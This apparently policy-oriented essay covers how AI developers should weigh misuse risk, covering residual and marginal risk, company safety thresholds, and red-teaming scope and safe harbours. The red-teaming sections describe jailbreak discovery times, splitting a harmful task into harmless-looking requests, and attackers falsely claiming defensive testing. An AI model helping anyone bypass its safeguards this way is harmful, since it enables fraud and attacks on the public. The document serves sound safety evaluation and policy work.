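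A ban can prevent harm even if the banned person returns. If a fraudster needs two weeks to set up a new account and find new victims, he isn't stealing during those two weeks. The assessor can credit the ban with that delay without assuming he has given up. But staff mistakes reduce that credit, as they would in the *Doe* case if an OpenAI employee did restore a flagged user's account the next day.

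### Newly outlawed uses

A new law may end some misuse, but the assessor should lower her estimate only by the amount of misuse she expects the law to prevent, and only from the date it applies. For example, the image editor with the 99% filter was letting through 10,000 requests a year for intimate pictures. If the EU's ban reduces requests by 30%, 7,000 a year will still get through.

The law may have more effect by changing what providers do. If a provider responds by removing the editing tool, the assessor can test that change. She has little reason to lower the estimate much if the provider only adds a sentence about the new law to its terms.

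### Retired models and open weights

A developer may withdraw a model from its chatbot but keep selling access to it through an API, the connection that lets other companies' software use the model. Suppose people misuse a model 70 times a month in the chatbot and 30 times a month through the API. The developer announces that it will "retire" the model in three months, but only from the chatbot. If half of the displaced misuse moves to the API, the total for the year is:

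(100 × 3) + (30 + 35) × 9 = 885 misuses

An assessor who thought the announcement meant the model was disappearing would have counted 300. She needs to know when each way of accessing the model will end, including business contracts that may let customers keep an old version longer. She should also ask what will replace the model, because some of the misuse may continue on the new one.

Open weights are harder still because the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so the closing rate for those copies in the model above is close to zero. A developer that publishes weights should therefore count misuse over the whole assessment period, without lowering its estimate to account for a later recall.

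People may eventually abandon an old model for a better, newer one. This reduces misuse of the old model, and its developer can fairly take that into account if it has evidence of how quickly people switch. But much of the misuse will have moved to the newer one, and someone with an old computer or a good reason to avoid attention may keep using a copy of the old model for years.

### What counts as evidence, and who should supply it

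Paragraph 3.6 requires evidence that a use will cease, so an owner's hope of moving out is not enough. Elsewhere, the guidance requires risk assessments to use scientifically based, authoritative and relevant information. A council must also write a summary for land it is likely to designate, giving the timescale of the risk and explaining the uncertainties behind the assessment.

For the fake bank letters, a finished update that outside testers have failed to defeat would be good evidence that they will stop. A date on the engineers' schedule would be weaker evidence, and a press release announcing the update would be weaker still. The best evidence comes after the update, when the company can check whether fraud has fallen. A drop in detected fraud isn't enough on its own, because the fraudsters may have become harder to detect.

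The developer should supply this evidence because it has the records and gains from a lower estimate. Chemical regulation offers a precedent in the EPA's 2024 procedures, under which a manufacturer that asks the agency to evaluate a chemical must provide all the necessary information that it has or could reasonably obtain. According to the EPA, this includes making inquiries throughout the company and with its suppliers and customers. The agency proposed in 2025 to lighten this burden, and the final version was still under White House review on 23 November (Legal 500, *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review*, 2026).

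When the stakes are high, someone outside the company should check the evidence. Outsiders can test whether a jailbreak still works, but they usually can't see how many banned users have returned, so the developer would have to show them the relevant records.

An assessor must also take good evidence seriously when it favours the developer. In September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, a federal appeals court cancelled both the EPA's restrictions on the solvent methylene chloride and the risk finding behind them. Bergeson (2026) explains in *The East Fork Decision* that the agency needs substantial evidence for such decisions and cannot dismiss information in its records without robust justification. According to Legal 500, the court also rejected the agency's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment where the record shows that they do. An assessor would be just as wrong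 to assume that a well-tested fix will fail because earlier ones did.

### When to reopen the assessment

If an estimate assumes that a misuse will stop, the developer should record the date on which it expects that to happen and what it expects to see afterwards. It should reopen the assessment if the date passes without a fix, somebody finds a new route to the misuse, a withdrawn feature returns, or misuse stays above the predicted level.

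Under the two models of the jailbreak, a developer could learn within six months that it had been too optimistic. The chance of finding an open route at that point is only about 5% if fixes are permanent but about 50% if new routes keep appearing, which makes the finding about ten times as likely under the second model. One such finding is a good reason to stop using the lower estimate, though it doesn't prove that fixes never last.

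The developer should also reopen the assessment when the risk falls. If the update arrives early and fraud almost disappears, honest customers shouldn't have to go through extra identity checks for the rest of the year.

### The promise of a fix

One objection to giving any credit for a fix that hasn't happened yet is that a developer can always promise one. The letter-writing company could announce an update whenever its estimate was too high, release the product, and announce another update when the first was late.

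Paragraph 3.6 already reduces this temptation, because the misuse counts until it stops. If the £4 million of fraud is spread evenly over the year, the first three months cost £1 million. With the £100,000 of harm from permitted letters, the total is £1.1 million, which is over the company's £1 million limit even if the update arrives on time and works perfectly.

A realistic estimate would be higher. Suppose the update should stop 90% of the fraud, which leaves £300,000 over the remaining nine months and makes £1.3 million for the year. Suppose also that there is a one in four chance that the update achieves nothing, in which case the fraud costs the full £4 million. The expected cost of the fraud is then:

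(0.75 × £1.3 million) + (0.25 × £4 million) ≈ £2 million

This is half the second assessor's first estimate, so the promise has received some credit. But it is still far too much for the company to release the product under its own rule.

The one-in-four figure should come from the company's record. If the company has missed half its previous dates, the assessor should use a less generous figure. She should also keep the original release date in the accounts. Otherwise, a company that renewed its promise every three months could report £1 million of expected fraud each time and never report the £4 million that its customers' victims had lost by the end of the year.

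The company could also finish the update before releasing the product. If the update proves to stop 90% of the fraud, the expected harm over the first year is £400,000 from fraud and £100,000 from permitted letters, which in total is half the limit. Waiting would leave a million people to write their own complaints about boilers for another three months. But a company that really expects to have the fix by then should expect to lose only those three months, and if it is wrong, it will find out before fraudsters have used the product.

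## How much weight a misuse gets once it is counted

The letter-writing company's second assessor listed fake bank letters and assigned them a figure of £4 million. That figure is the weight of the misuse in the decision to release. An assessor can list every foreseeable misuse and still give one so little weight that it barely affects the decision, for example because she assumes the filter will catch it.

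Barrett and colleagues separate listing misuses from deciding how much weight each one gets. They want a developer to identify reasonably foreseeable misuses, determine which could have severe effects, and set thresholds for the risk it will not tolerate. They also want it to track important risks that nobody can measure yet. A risk listed without a number is easier to correct than one left off the list, because the next assessor can see what is missing.

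### Inherent and residual risk

The dye factory posed one risk without its fence and a smaller one with it, and a chatbot's inherent and residual risk differ in the same way. If the safeguards prevent a share *e* of the harm, then:

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − *e*)

Suppose a chatbot without safeguards would help criminals do £100 million of damage a year, and its developer believes that the safeguards prevent 99% of it. The residual risk is £1 million. If the safeguards really prevent 95%, it is £5 million. They are only four percentage points worse than the developer thought, but the harm is five times as large. Had the inherent risk been £1 million, the same mistake would have cost just £40,000. An assessor therefore needs the inherent figure to know how precisely she has to measure the safeguards. (These figures, like the others in this section's examples, are invented.)

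If she assumes that the safeguards work, *e* is 1 and the residual risk is zero, whatever the inherent risk. A model with no knowledge of nerve agents then gets the same score as one that could design them but refuses. The zero also removes the reason to check the safeguards, because the assessment shows no risk for them to reduce. The misuse is still on the list, but it has no effect on the decision.

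The share *e* should also measure the harm prevented, which may be much less than the share of requests blocked. Suppose a filter stops 99 requests out of 100, and a determined user tries 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are seldom independent, since a filter that catches one wording will often catch a similar one, and the developer may close the account after the tenth try. But persistent people still get through more often than single requests do.

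The developer should base its release decision on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. It should publish the inherent risk, which is the risk without safeguards, beside it, but not as a forecast.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) assesses the model's risk both without and with safeguards. Meta could not rule out that the model without safeguards posed a "high" risk in chemical and biological weapons and in cyberattacks. It rated the risk remaining with safeguards "moderate or lower" and released the model. A reader who saw only the second rating would not know how much the release depended on the safeguards.

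### Marginal risk

Residual risk still includes harm that people would have done without the model, which marginal risk leaves out. If *p*₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, *p*₁ the chance with it, *S* the severity of the harm and *N* the number of attempts, then:

marginal risk = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *S* × *N*

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some crime, and a new model raises their chance of success from 2.0% to 2.8%. The model adds eight successes a year, taking the total from 20 to 28. If each success does £50,000 of damage, the marginal risk is £400,000 a year. The total damage is £1.4 million, but £1 million of that would have occurred anyway.

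A developer could also say that the model makes success 1.4 times as likely, which sounds more alarming than an increase of 0.8 percentage points. The ratio means little without the original success rate. A ratio of 1.4 would add 200 successes per 1,000 attempts if half of all attempts already succeeded, but only 0.04 per 1,000 if one in 10,000 did.

The formula also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, but a model that makes a crime look easy may attract people who would never have tried it. If attempts rise to 1,500, the model will have added 22 successes, bringing the total from 20 to 42. When the number of attempts or the severity is likely to change, the assessor should subtract the estimated total harm without the model from the estimated total with it.

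### A laboratory trial with novices

The difference between *p*₁ and *p*₀ is hard to measure for weapons, because researchers can't ask volunteers to make them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used laboratory work that involves some of the same skills. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together imitate "reverse genetics", which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a kind that scientists use to carry genes into cells.

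The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to pick from the stores.

The main test was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI help (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three. This small gap is not evidence that AI made people worse at the tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI preventing most successes or more than doubling them.

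Other results were slightly more favourable to AI. About 69% of the group with AI grew cells, against 55% of the other group, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers monitored. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI help made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

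An assessor who applied that estimate to the 1,000 criminals would again get about eight extra successes. But she would also have to report the interval, which runs from about five fewer successes to 32 more. And she would be assuming that a ratio from one laboratory task holds for an entire crime.

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the success rates it produced. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants had an easier job than a real attacker because they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but they had only four hours' training in using AI. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

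The age of the models is a bigger problem for assessing a current system. Most participants began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, and users have had more practice. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. The companies had also switched off their safety classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers, so the trial is closer to a test of inherent risk than of residual risk. Its figure for *p*₁ is out of date, but its design is well worth repeating with current models.

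### What four companies track

Without good figures for likelihood, AI companies mostly weight misuse with thresholds. A threshold describes a dangerous capability, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards. The main published examples are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. All four also cover dangers from the AI itself, which the table leaves out.

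| Company | Malicious uses with a threshold | What a model must be able to do to reach it | Left to other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | Give novices meaningful help with known weapons, or remove the obstacles to large-scale hacking | Political persuasion, influence operations |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation | Help enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", with a lower level for some weapons | Less serious risks |
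| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training, or replace scarce experts in designing new weapons | Concerns short of catastrophe |
| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; fraud and extortion at scale | Contribute substantially to a scenario that could end in catastrophe | Harms that develop gradually or that people can partly remedy |

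The thresholds concern what the model can do, so the companies first have to assess it without its safeguards. OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, since a skilled attacker may get past refusals. Meta typically tests before it adds safeguards, and Google separately assesses inherent and residual risk. Anthropic evaluates what its models can do and then publishes an analysis of the "absolute risk" that remains after its safeguards.

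A model that crosses a threshold can still reach the public. Meta's current framework permits release once Meta shows that safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The earlier version that Bengio and colleagues described did not allow the release of a model rated "high".

The companies disagree most about the less severe misuses. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fake bank letters don't meet the severity requirement and probably don't count as new.

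OpenAI decided in 2025 that persuasion also did not qualify for tracking under its framework. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it now deals with persuasion by restricting political campaigning and lobbying, setting rules for its models' behaviour, and investigating misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond to persuasive AI too, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. Google has a threshold for manipulation, which it calls exploratory. An operation to mislead voters could therefore trigger stronger safeguards for a Google model but have no effect under OpenAI's framework.

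Companies still act against misuses that appear only in their usage policies, through ordinary enforcement. OpenAI's threat reports, for example, describe closing the accounts of propagandists. But account closures mostly come after release. These misuses get no weight in the procedure designed to delay a dangerous model, so they can delay a release only if the company has another review with that power.

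The wording of the thresholds also leaves the companies a lot of discretion. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this wording sets no level of assurance, and so commits the company to little. A rule that allowed, say, a one in 10,000 chance of a severe attack each year would be hard to apply, but outsiders could argue about whether OpenAI had met it.

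### The baselines behind the thresholds

The words "help" and "contribute" in the table only make sense in comparison with something else, so each company also has to choose a baseline:

- OpenAI compares the help a novice gets with the tools that existed in 2021.
- Google imagines a world without generative AI.
- Meta considers what people could do with existing tools but without general-purpose AI.
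- Anthropic, for new kinds of weapon, gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

These baselines stay the same when a competitor releases a new model. A model that gives novices dangerous help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered crosses OpenAI's threshold, even if other chatbots already give the same help.

Rivals matter again when the company decides whether to accept the risk. Google may conclude that a release adds little danger because another public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the rival's release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

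Anthropic makes the argument harder to use. If comparison with other developers is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution to the total is small.

### Astra and Opus 5.5

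On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra met its highest threshold, "Critical", in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold and described strengthening its safeguards throughout training.

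The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, which was to be defined later. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused part of its training for two weeks and named Astra its first Critical model for cybersecurity on 1 September. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities.

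The Critical rating and the decision to release can both be right, because the rating concerns inherent risk and the release depended on OpenAI's view of the residual risk. But because the inherent risk is so high, a small error in judging the refusals or the testers matters far more than it would for an older model. OpenAI was also sensible to act when it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. If there is a 30% chance that a model can break into well-defended systems unaided, that danger deserves a good deal of weight before anyone has proved it.

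Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters. The company's policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI that might sabotage human control, and for automated research, but none specifically for cyberattacks. If a new model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic must maintain protections that include filters, controls on who may bypass them, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks.

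Anthropic publishes full risk reports every three to six months, and the policy does not require one for each release. A new public model like Opus 5.5 requires a separate analysis only if Anthropic judges it significantly more capable than every model whose risks in these areas it has already analysed publicly.

The same ability can get a different weight depending on who built the model. If Anthropic had built Astra, the model's hacking abilities would not have crossed any cyberattack threshold in the company's policy, although Anthropic could have added them to a risk report or restricted them through its usage policy. If OpenAI had built Opus 5.5, it would have had to compare that model's hacking abilities with its own High and Critical thresholds.

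Anthropic's rules on delay have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Under the current policy, its firm commitments to delay cover only models that could automate AI research, and depend on what competitors do. For instance, Anthropic would delay such a model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one.

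### When every release raises the baseline

Anthropic gives a serious reason for taking competitors into account. If one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. A simpler argument is that a decision can only affect the harm that depends on it. If anyone can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, withholding another model will protect few people and deprive honest users of its benefits.

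Comparing each model with the latest rival can miss the cumulative increase in risk, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and succeed in 2.0% of them. Five companies then release models in turn, and each model raises the success rate by half a percentage point. Each company's assessor reports five extra successes per 1,000 attempts, so if every company accepts up to six, all five models pass. Together they raise the success rate to 4.5%, which adds 25 successes a year. The same can happen when a single company releases a series of updates, and baselines in environmental review have a similar problem.

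Two companies can both leave the same harm out of their assessments if each counts only the risk that its own release adds. Suppose they finish equally good models in the same week, and either model would raise the success rate of attempted crimes from 2.0% to 2.8%. Each company reasons that the other will release anyway, so its own marginal risk is zero. Both release, and eight more crimes succeed per 1,000 attempts, but neither company's assessment includes them.

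A fixed baseline prevents this. Against the original 2.0%, the fifth model's assessment would show 25 extra successes, and both companies in the second example would report eight. But fixed baselines become outdated. A comparison with 2021 will eventually attribute to each new model everything people have learned from AI since then, including things no company could now take back.

A fixed baseline is better for deciding how strong the safeguards must be, because it still counts earlier increases in risk. A comparison with today's alternatives is better for estimating what a delay would achieve, provided that the would-be misuser could actually use those alternatives. For example, a fraudster who has only a phone can't replace a chatbot with a free model that needs £20,000 of hardware.

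### Harm the model did not cause

A company could set a limit on all the harm that people do with its model, including harm they would have done without it. It would then not have to guess what else those people would have used, and competitors' bad behavior would not loosen the limit.

But this rule counts harm that the model did not cause. Of the 28 successful crimes in the earlier example, 20 would have happened anyway. If the limit were 25, the company would have to withhold a model to prevent at most eight crimes. The same rule would be absurd for other products. Fraudsters write many of their letters in word processors, but nobody thinks withdrawing word processors would end fraud.

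The objection is convincing if a developer uses the limit alone to decide whether to release a model. It is weaker if crossing the limit only obliges the company to look more closely, because a developer can sometimes prevent more harm than its model adds. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about making a weapon, and everything he wants to know is in a library book. The model adds almost nothing to the risk, but the developer may be the only organisation that knows what he is planning. If it reports him, it may stop an attack that he could have carried out with the book. An assessor who looked only at marginal risk would see no reason to monitor such conversations.

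The published thresholds are relative to a baseline. OpenAI's refers to "counterfactual assistance" and Google's to "additional" expected harm, so both leave out what people could have done at the baseline. The practical disagreement is mostly about how old the baseline should be and whether a rival's carelessness can excuse weaker safeguards. An old, fixed baseline seems better for setting safeguards. Using a comparison with rivals to justify weaker ones should require strong evidence and approval from people who did not build the product, as Anthropic's policy partly does.

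### Fraud and rare catastrophes

The £4 million of fraud is certain to look small beside a chemical attack that does £10 billion of damage, even before anyone counts the deaths. Once likelihood comes in, the comparison is closer. The two have equal expected costs if the chance that the model causes such an attack in a given year is:

£4 million ÷ £10 billion = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500

The fraud outweighs the attack if the chance is lower than that. The chance is surely lower for the letter-writing chatbot, which gives almost no help with chemistry, but it may not be for a leading general-purpose model.

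A chatbot with 100 times as many users will attract roughly 100 times as many fraudsters and 100 times as many people who want weapons, so the number of users doesn't determine which misuse should get more weight. Greater ability is more likely to change their relative weight. A stronger model might get a would-be poisoner past the step that used to stop him, but it can do little to improve a fake bank letter that already convinces pensioners.

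The chance of an attack is also very uncertain, and how an assessor handles that uncertainty can decide the result. Suppose she trusts two experts equally, and one puts the chance at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 100,000. If she takes the geometric mean, about 1 in 3,200, the expected cost is about £3 million, which is less than the fraud. If she takes the ordinary average, about 1 in 200, the expected cost is £50 million. The ordinary average is the right figure for expected cost because the higher estimate may be correct, and that possibility accounts for nearly all of the expected cost.

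This gives a lot of power to anyone who names a frightening number, so an expert should have to describe how the attack would happen and which steps the model would make easier. OpenAI and Meta both require a plausible causal route before they track a danger.

Developers have reasons to give a catastrophe more weight than its expected harm alone would justify. Deaths from a nerve agent are irreversible, whereas a bank can refund a customer who loses money to fraud. A company can also learn from its first 50 cases of fraud and improve its filter before the next 350, but waiting until a first large attack to start learning may be far too late.

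None of this justifies ignoring fraud. Ten thousand chatbots like the letter-writing company's would cause £40 billion of fraud a year, which is still below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. Of the four developers, only Meta sets a threshold specifically for fraud. It covers long-running scams in which AI finds the victims, wins their trust and moves the money, at a much lower cost than would be possible without advanced AI. This is welcome, but it applies only to large-scale losses, and those from 400 people with fake bank letters would probably not qualify.

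A developer should set separate limits for the two kinds of harm. If it puts them in one total, a large estimate for catastrophe can make the fraud look negligible. A single limit could also let a reduction in fraud offset a greater risk of catastrophe. Suppose a company improves its fraud filter and prevents £3 million in losses a year. It could then launch a feature that adds a 3 in 10,000 yearly chance of the £10 billion attack, and the total would stay the same despite the greater risk of mass poisoning.

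## What red-teaming covers and who may do it

When a developer claims that its safeguards prevent 99% of some harm, much of its evidence comes from red-teaming. The AI Lab Watch blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes that four companies said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and that all four responded with safeguards. If their red teams try too little, or try the wrong things, the residual risk will look smaller than it is.

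### Choosing the scope

Before testing starts, somebody has to decide what the testers will try and what they will have to work with. The letter-writing company might make these choices for its chatbot:

| Choice | Example | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Fraudulent letters only | A conclusion about fraud, but none about threats |
| Attacker | A stranger with an ordinary account | A conclusion about customers, but none about dishonest staff |
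| Skill | A retired fraud investigator | A judgement on whether the letters would fool anyone |
| Time and money | One week and £500 | An estimate of what similar effort would achieve |
| Version | The product that will go on sale | A forecast for that product until it changes |
| Safeguards off | The model without refusals or filters | An estimate of inherent risk |
| Safeguards on | The model as customers will meet it | An estimate of residual risk |

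The investigator can tell a convincing bank letter from a clumsy one, but she may know little about jailbreaks. The American digital rights group CDT (2024) recommended that developers include subject experts in their red teams, teach the teams common ways of bypassing safeguards, and have them work in realistic deployment settings.

Testing with the safeguards both on and off is useful because a refusal alone doesn't show what information the model could provide. A jailbreak may leave a model less capable than it would be with no safeguards, so a developer that assumes full capability after every jailbreak may overestimate the harm. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report how easily people can bypass the safeguards, how well the model performs when they do, and how often the safeguards block harmless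 requests. The last measure would show how much the safeguards hinder nurses and other honest users.

The same report recommends a separate judgement for each major way of offering a model, because access tiers and platforms can have different safeguards. GPT-6 Astra would need at least two judgements, one for the public version and one for the testers' version.

### Requests that break no rule

A red team that works from the usage policy will test what the policy forbids. The letter-writing company bans only impersonation, so its testers might request 500 letters in someone else's name. If the filter stopped 490 of them, the company could report a 2% failure rate. But the testers would not have asked for a threatening letter to a former partner, because the policy permits it, and the chatbot might write one every time.

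Dividing a task into permitted requests has a similar effect. The group behind the spying campaign that Anthropic discovered in 2025 gave Claude small jobs that each looked harmless. A tester who judged each answer separately might have passed most of them.

The company could give some of its testers a harmful aim, such as frightening a former partner, and let them use any request, forbidden or not. It would then score how much the chatbot helped with that aim. These scores are harder to compare across versions than results from a fixed set of 500 requests, so the company has reason to keep the fixed set too. Neither test would reveal much about the eleven-year-old and her companion chatbot, because she has no harmful aim. To assess her case, the company needs testers who study months of ordinary conversation.

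### How hard the testers try

According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), test results give only a lower bound on what people can do with a model, because people outside the laboratory may find approaches the evaluators never tried. Developers therefore know they need more protection than the results imply, but not how much more.

Many misuse attempts could succeed even if every attempt in a long red-team test fails. If a tester makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, she can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 1%. At that rate, up to about 10,000 of a million attempts a year could succeed. The calculation generously assumes that her attempts are independent and typical of what real misusers would try.

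The time allowed can bias the result in either direction. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes 20 hours on average, and the chance of success is the same in every hour. (These figures are invented.) The chance of finding one within *t* hours is then:

1 − e^(−t/20)

A tester with two hours has about a 10% chance of success, so about nine in ten such tests would find nothing. A developer that took a failed test as proof of safety would badly underestimate the risk from an attacker willing to spend a week. A tester with 40 hours has about an 86% chance. If she succeeds and the developer assumes that every fraudster will too, it will overestimate the harm from people who give up after an hour, only about 5% of whom would succeed.

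However, fraudsters can share what they find. Suppose 400 of them each spend an hour on the problem, and anyone who gets through does £10,000 of damage. If they work alone, about 20 succeed and the damage is about £200,000. But in their combined 400 hours, at least one of them almost certainly finds a jailbreak, and if he posts it on a forum the damage could reach £4 million. A realistic budget therefore depends on how patient each misuser is and how well misusers communicate.

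The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report compares two models released six months apart. The Institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different harmful requests, in this case about biology. They needed about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than 7 hours for the later one.

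The experts succeeded both times, so a report that gave only the success rate would have shown no improvement. If the test had been limited to one hour, the later model would have passed, and its developer might have concluded that no universal jailbreak existed. The later model's safeguards took these experts roughly 40 times as long to defeat. The times don't measure how long a novice would take, and a novice who can copy the jailbreak needs hardly any time.

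### The AI Security Institute's five steps

AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which the Institute published before it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, sets out a procedure for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards. Some keep dangerous people out, some stop users who have access from getting harmful help, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
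3. Gather evidence that they work, for example from red-teaming, from fixed sets of test requests and from automated attacks. People outside the company should either collect some of this evidence or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them.

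The first step is to turn usage policies into requirements that a developer can test. In the Institute's example, a rule that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. For the letter-writing company, "customers must not impersonate a bank" would become "the chatbot must not let a fraudster with an ordinary account produce a convincing bank letter". The first assessor left the fraud out because it was banned, but under this procedure the ban requires the company to find out how often fraudsters succeed.

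The Institute also lets developers take requirements from their safety frameworks and other commitments. But if neither these nor the usage policy mentions threatening letters, the first step won't add them.

The fifth step includes a justification but no fixed pass mark. In later work, the AI Security Institute considered which measurements of safeguards developers should use and what thresholds they could set for a given level of risk, to make decisions about release and access more transparent. The letter-writing company might decide, for example, that getting a usable bank letter must take an experienced tester at least 50 hours. Outsiders could question whether 50 hours is enough more easily than they could question a promise of "robust" safeguards.

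The Institute recommends sharing the final justification with outside reviewers and publishing a version without the sensitive details. Readers of that version would want to know how long the testers worked and what they were allowed to try, because testers could report finding no serious problem after a year of work or after an afternoon.

### Researchers who test without permission

Five of the six providers that Pandit and colleagues examined prohibit jailbreaking and reverse engineering in their consumer terms. A university researcher who tests a chatbot under false names could lose her accounts, and in some countries she might also worry about being sued or prosecuted. If she is cautious, she might study something else, and the developer would lose a free test by someone who doesn't benefit from a reassuring result.

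*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections for researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws. Companies would promise not to take legal action against them. Companies would also promise not to close their accounts, or at least provide a fair way to get the work approved or appeal a closure. The second protection matters because a researcher who loses access to her account can't finish her study, even if she faces no legal action.

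*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, calls for a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports on a broad range of flaws and protect the people who send them, and a way to pass each report to every developer it might affect. A jailbreak that works on one company's model will often work on another's, so reporting it to a single company can leave the rest exposed.

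HackerOne, which runs programmes for outsiders to report security flaws, has since made part of this a standard commitment. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), organisations that adopt its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor agree to treat such research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. They also grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms and support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work.

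HackerOne's customers can adopt the commitment, but Help Net Security does not name any that had done so. It applies only to systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, so if the researcher tests a tutoring app built on another company's model, the app owner's permission may not cover what she does to the model.

Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, also permit red-teaming, but often only for a narrow task. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the company's test questions about biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to apply or be invited, and had to sign a confidentiality agreement that kept them from freely publishing what they learned. The program was a sensible way to examine one severe risk without spreading dangerous information, but it did not reward people for finding other misuse,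 such as getting GPT-5 to write convincing fake bank letters.

The main argument against broad protection is that misusers will claim it too. The 2025 spying group told Claude that it was doing defensive tests. A safe harbour therefore has to depend on conduct, such as reporting a flaw promptly and using one's own test accounts instead of real victims, rather than on stated intentions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes "targeted" safe harbours for research and auditing. For auditors, the protection would depend on following established best practices, and it should not leave nobody liable for harm.

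### When the output is itself a crime

A company can waive its own terms, but not the criminal law. In the UK it is a crime to make or possess sexual images of children, including entirely artificial ones. A red team that got a model to produce such an image could therefore have committed an offence.

The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that companies were therefore "legally blocked" from testing for these images or faced significant legal risk, and could not tell when their safeguards failed. The AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* says that most of them relied on indirect and imperfect methods. A developer could, for instance, check only whether its system refuses a written request, which would not show what the model would draw if a refusal failed.

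On 12 November 2025 the government announced an amendment to let authorised organisations test for this material. Its press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), gives AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of possible testers. The foundation, a charity that finds such images and has them removed, acted on 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024.

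The amendment lets the Home Secretary or another Secretary of State make regulations that would give authorised testers a defence to certain offences while they check whether a system can produce the prohibited material, or whether somebody adapted it to do so. These offences include those involving child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Fraud, hacking and weapons offences are not included, so people who test for those get no new protection.

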